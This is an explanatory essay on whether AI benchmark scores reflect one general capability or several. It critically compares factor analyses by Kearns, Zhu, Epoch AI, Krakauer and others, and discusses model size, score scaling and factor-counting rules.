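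### Model size as a rival explanation

The most obvious difference between groups of models is size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice problems that range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. A curve based on the logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

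Kearns's own statistical model, which includes size, had no factor as dominant as this. It is tempting to conclude that accounting for size broke up the general factor, but Kearns changed two things at once. Besides adding size, the new model used transformed scores. Apart from some rescaling, each score *s* became

log((s − g) / (1 − s))

where *g* is the score from guessing. The transformation stretches differences near the top of the scale. On a task with two options, a rise from 94% to 99% counts about three and a half times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%. Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

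| Version | Share of common variance for the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Transforming the scores changed the factor structure, and adding model size made almost no further difference. The three larger factors in the last row still track size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each. The same models and answers can therefore produce either one dominant factor or two of similar importance, depending on how the researcher scales the scores. Rotation can also change the share of variance each factor explains, so these shares are a poor guide to the number of capabilities.

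A simpler analysis by Kearns does isolate the effect of size. It predicts each subtask score from size alone and then correlates the residuals. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between subtasks, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one subtask still tend to do well on the others.

Kearns also tested how well capabilities estimated from 18 subtasks predict scores on the remaining one. For each held-out subtask, the analysis learned the relationship from the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's model was better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but its advantage over the principal-components method was not statistically significant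 (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that advantage came from a single subtask, on reasoning about the order of events. Comparing the two methods subtask by subtask suits the design better, and the published errors then give a p-value of about 0.18, which is also not significant.

### Removing a confounder or removing the capability

Whether researchers should adjust for model size depends on how size affects scores. Size may raise scores by making models more capable, much as children get better at both reading and arithmetic as they get older. Adjusting for age removes much of the correlation between the two skills, even though older children are better at both. Size may also raise scores without improving the capability that a test is meant to measure, for example if larger models remember more of the test questions.

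Kearns's correlations cannot distinguish these possibilities. Here are two accounts that both fit the fall from 0.64 to 0.48:

- There is one general capability, with a loading of 0.8 on every subtask. Size accounts for 48% of the differences between models in that capability, and affects scores only through it.
- Size acts directly on every score and accounts for 31% of its variance. A separate ability, unrelated to size, accounts for another 33%.

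Under the first account, adjusting for size removes almost half of the variation in the capability we wanted to measure. Under the second, it removes a confounder and leaves the separate ability. If we trained a small model on better data until it matched a larger one on some of the subtasks, we would expect it to catch up on the rest under the first account. Under the second, we would have no reason to expect this unless the better data had improved the separate ability. Kearns notes that the study is purely observational and recommends experiments that intervene on the models.

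For many purposes, adjusting for model size would be a mistake. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do, including anything it can do because it is large. Adjusting makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether two benchmarks have anything in common besides bigger models doing better on both.

### When structure and prediction disagree

Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that other benchmarks miss. Zhu kept 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which compares models' work on professional tasks; a test of command-line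 work; and two tests of customer-service agents. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

Zhu wrote down four predictions and their thresholds before collecting the data. The structural ones concerned the factors:

1. The first factor would dominate. It did, with 74.5% of the common variance when Zhu extracted three factors.
2. It would track release date, and adjusting for date would lower its share by at least 15 percentage points. Date explained about half of the variation in the factor, but the share fell by 14.9 points, just short of the threshold. The margin of error ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.
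3. After the adjustment, the economic benchmarks would form a factor of their own. They did not, because parallel analysis supported only one factor.

Zhu based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which accounting for size lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu later corrected the reading but did not change the threshold.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, along with a harder command-line test that Zhu had classed as scientific coding and a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong answers. That factor also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two. "Economic capability" would therefore be too narrow a name for it.

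To test the fourth prediction, which was about forecasting, Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055.

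The structural test found one factor, while the predictive test favoured several. Zhu attributes this difference to the structural test's stricter threshold. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis required a second eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91. Structure too weak to count as a factor can still improve forecasts, and a small but consistent improvement is much easier to detect.

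Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048) than for the economic ones, so the information they add to a plain average is not specifically economic. Part of the gain may come from more flexible weighting. The average counts every benchmark equally, whereas a regression on three factors can give more weight to the benchmarks that most resemble the target, including the other economic ones. Zhu did not withhold all four economic benchmarks at once, which would be a harder test.

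The advantage also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two kinds of linear regression, but two decision-tree methods did better with the single average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate overall, and with so few configurations they may have fitted noise in the three factors, which is a reason to trust the linear results more. However, Zhu did not specify in advance which method would count, so the evidence for several factors is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

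### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Some studies agree with Zhu's finding of a single factor, and others do not. Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one clear component and a borderline second. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested only creativity, in areas such as storytelling, humour and problem solving, and found a single creativity factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

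| Study | Models | Tests in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Five factors, two or three of them large |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 averages from 67 datasets | One factor |

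Much of the disagreement may come from the rule for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser criterion (eigenvalues above 1) together with a threshold for the total variance explained. With 60 models and 44 benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 even if the scores were random. Fewer would exceed 1 with real scores, because their strong first component leaves less variance for the others. Even so, finding eight factors under this rule is compatible with finding one or two under parallel analysis.

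The factors found also depend on the choice of tests. A suite can reveal a separate mathematical factor only if it contains several mathematics tests, because the analysis can't distinguish what is specific to a single test from error. Averaging tests before the analysis makes the largest component account for more of the variance. Suppose there are 60 tests, ten in each of six domains, and every pair correlates at 0.5. The largest component of the 60 tests accounts for 51% of the variance. If we first average the ten tests in each domain, the averages correlate at 0.91 and the largest component accounts for 92%, even though the models are the same. Beaty and colleagues analysed domain averages, so their 81.5% is not comparable with the figure for Epoch AI's first component, which accounted for about half of the variance across individual benchmarks.

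A single creativity factor may also lack discriminant validity, since models that are good at everything would produce one too. Beaty and colleagues report that their factor correlates with knowledge and reasoning but is separable from both. They also found that telling models to "be creative" raised their scores far more than switching on reasoning did. This is evidence that the scores respond to something other than reasoning, though the instruction may change what a model attempts more than what it can do.

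Finally, factors depend on which companies' models are in the sample. Epoch AI's second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which agents operate computers, and negative weights to some benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities at the time. If Anthropic trained Claude more heavily on vision, or if the sample left Claude out, the component might disappear even though no other model's abilities had changed. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have strengthened existing patterns.

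Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A new task that no developer had trained for would distinguish them, because general capability should predict success on it only in the deep world. Epoch AI notes that such a task is hard to find when developers do not disclose their training data.

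### Whether the general factor is weakening

If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor could weaken as developers specialise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, argues that this has begun. It divides models into four periods and calculates the share of variance that the largest component explains on four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
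| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is close to meaningless. Even if four models took four unrelated tests, the largest component would account for around 60% of the variance on average, because so few scores are bound to correlate by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive.

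The fall from 92% to 80% involves more models, and Krakauer attributes a similar fall on five benchmarks to real differences in how companies built their models. Saturation could also cause such a fall. As scores bunch near the top of a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation after removing the largest component from scores on five benchmarks. The remainders have an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the largest component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the remainders add up to roughly zero for each model, and a model above average on one must be below average on others. With five such remainders, the average correlation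 has to be close to −1/4 whether or not there is a trade-off. The individual correlations are more informative. Mathematics and science remained linked, as did programming and simple arithmetic, though the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods.

In one analysis, Krakauer tests whether the component keeps its identity by adding models in order of release and measuring how far the component's direction turns, which reflects how much the benchmark weights change. The direction never turned by more than 0.57 degrees on four benchmarks, but adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees on five. Krakauer calls this "The Great Rotation", although the weights before and after it are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. The result is better evidence of stability than of change, though most of the models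 are the same from one step to the next.

### General factors from separate test suites

In a more demanding test, psychologists gave the same people several batteries designed by different researchers and compared the general factors extracted from each. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, these factors correlated above 0.95, so the choice of battery hardly affected how people ranked on general ability.

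The closest results for AI models only partly show whether capabilities keep their identity across test suites. The Epoch Capabilities Index predicted METR's time horizons about as well as a correlation of 0.92 would allow, but the time horizon summarises one suite of mostly software tasks and is not a general factor. Kearns and Zhu predicted scores on held-out tests from scores on other tests, but all the tests came from the same collection. The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* comes from a separate suite, but that suite is designed to measure something other than general ability.

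A closer equivalent would be to give the same models two suites built by different teams, extract a general factor from each suite, and correlate the two factors. The models would also need to be of similar age, because progress over time can inflate the correlation. Suppose the factors correlate at only 0.5 among models released at the same time. If progress over the years adds nine times as much variance to each factor as there is among those models, the correlation across all the models will be (9 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 0.95. That would match the figure for people, but most of the agreement would come from newer models being better.

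Even if factor scores on the two suites had a correlation of 0.95 among models of the same age, the suites would rank about one pair of models in ten in opposite orders, assuming the scores were normally distributed. In Lewis's terms, the two factors might be near enough to share the name "general capability", but a buyer choosing between two closely matched models could still find that each suite ranks a different one higher.
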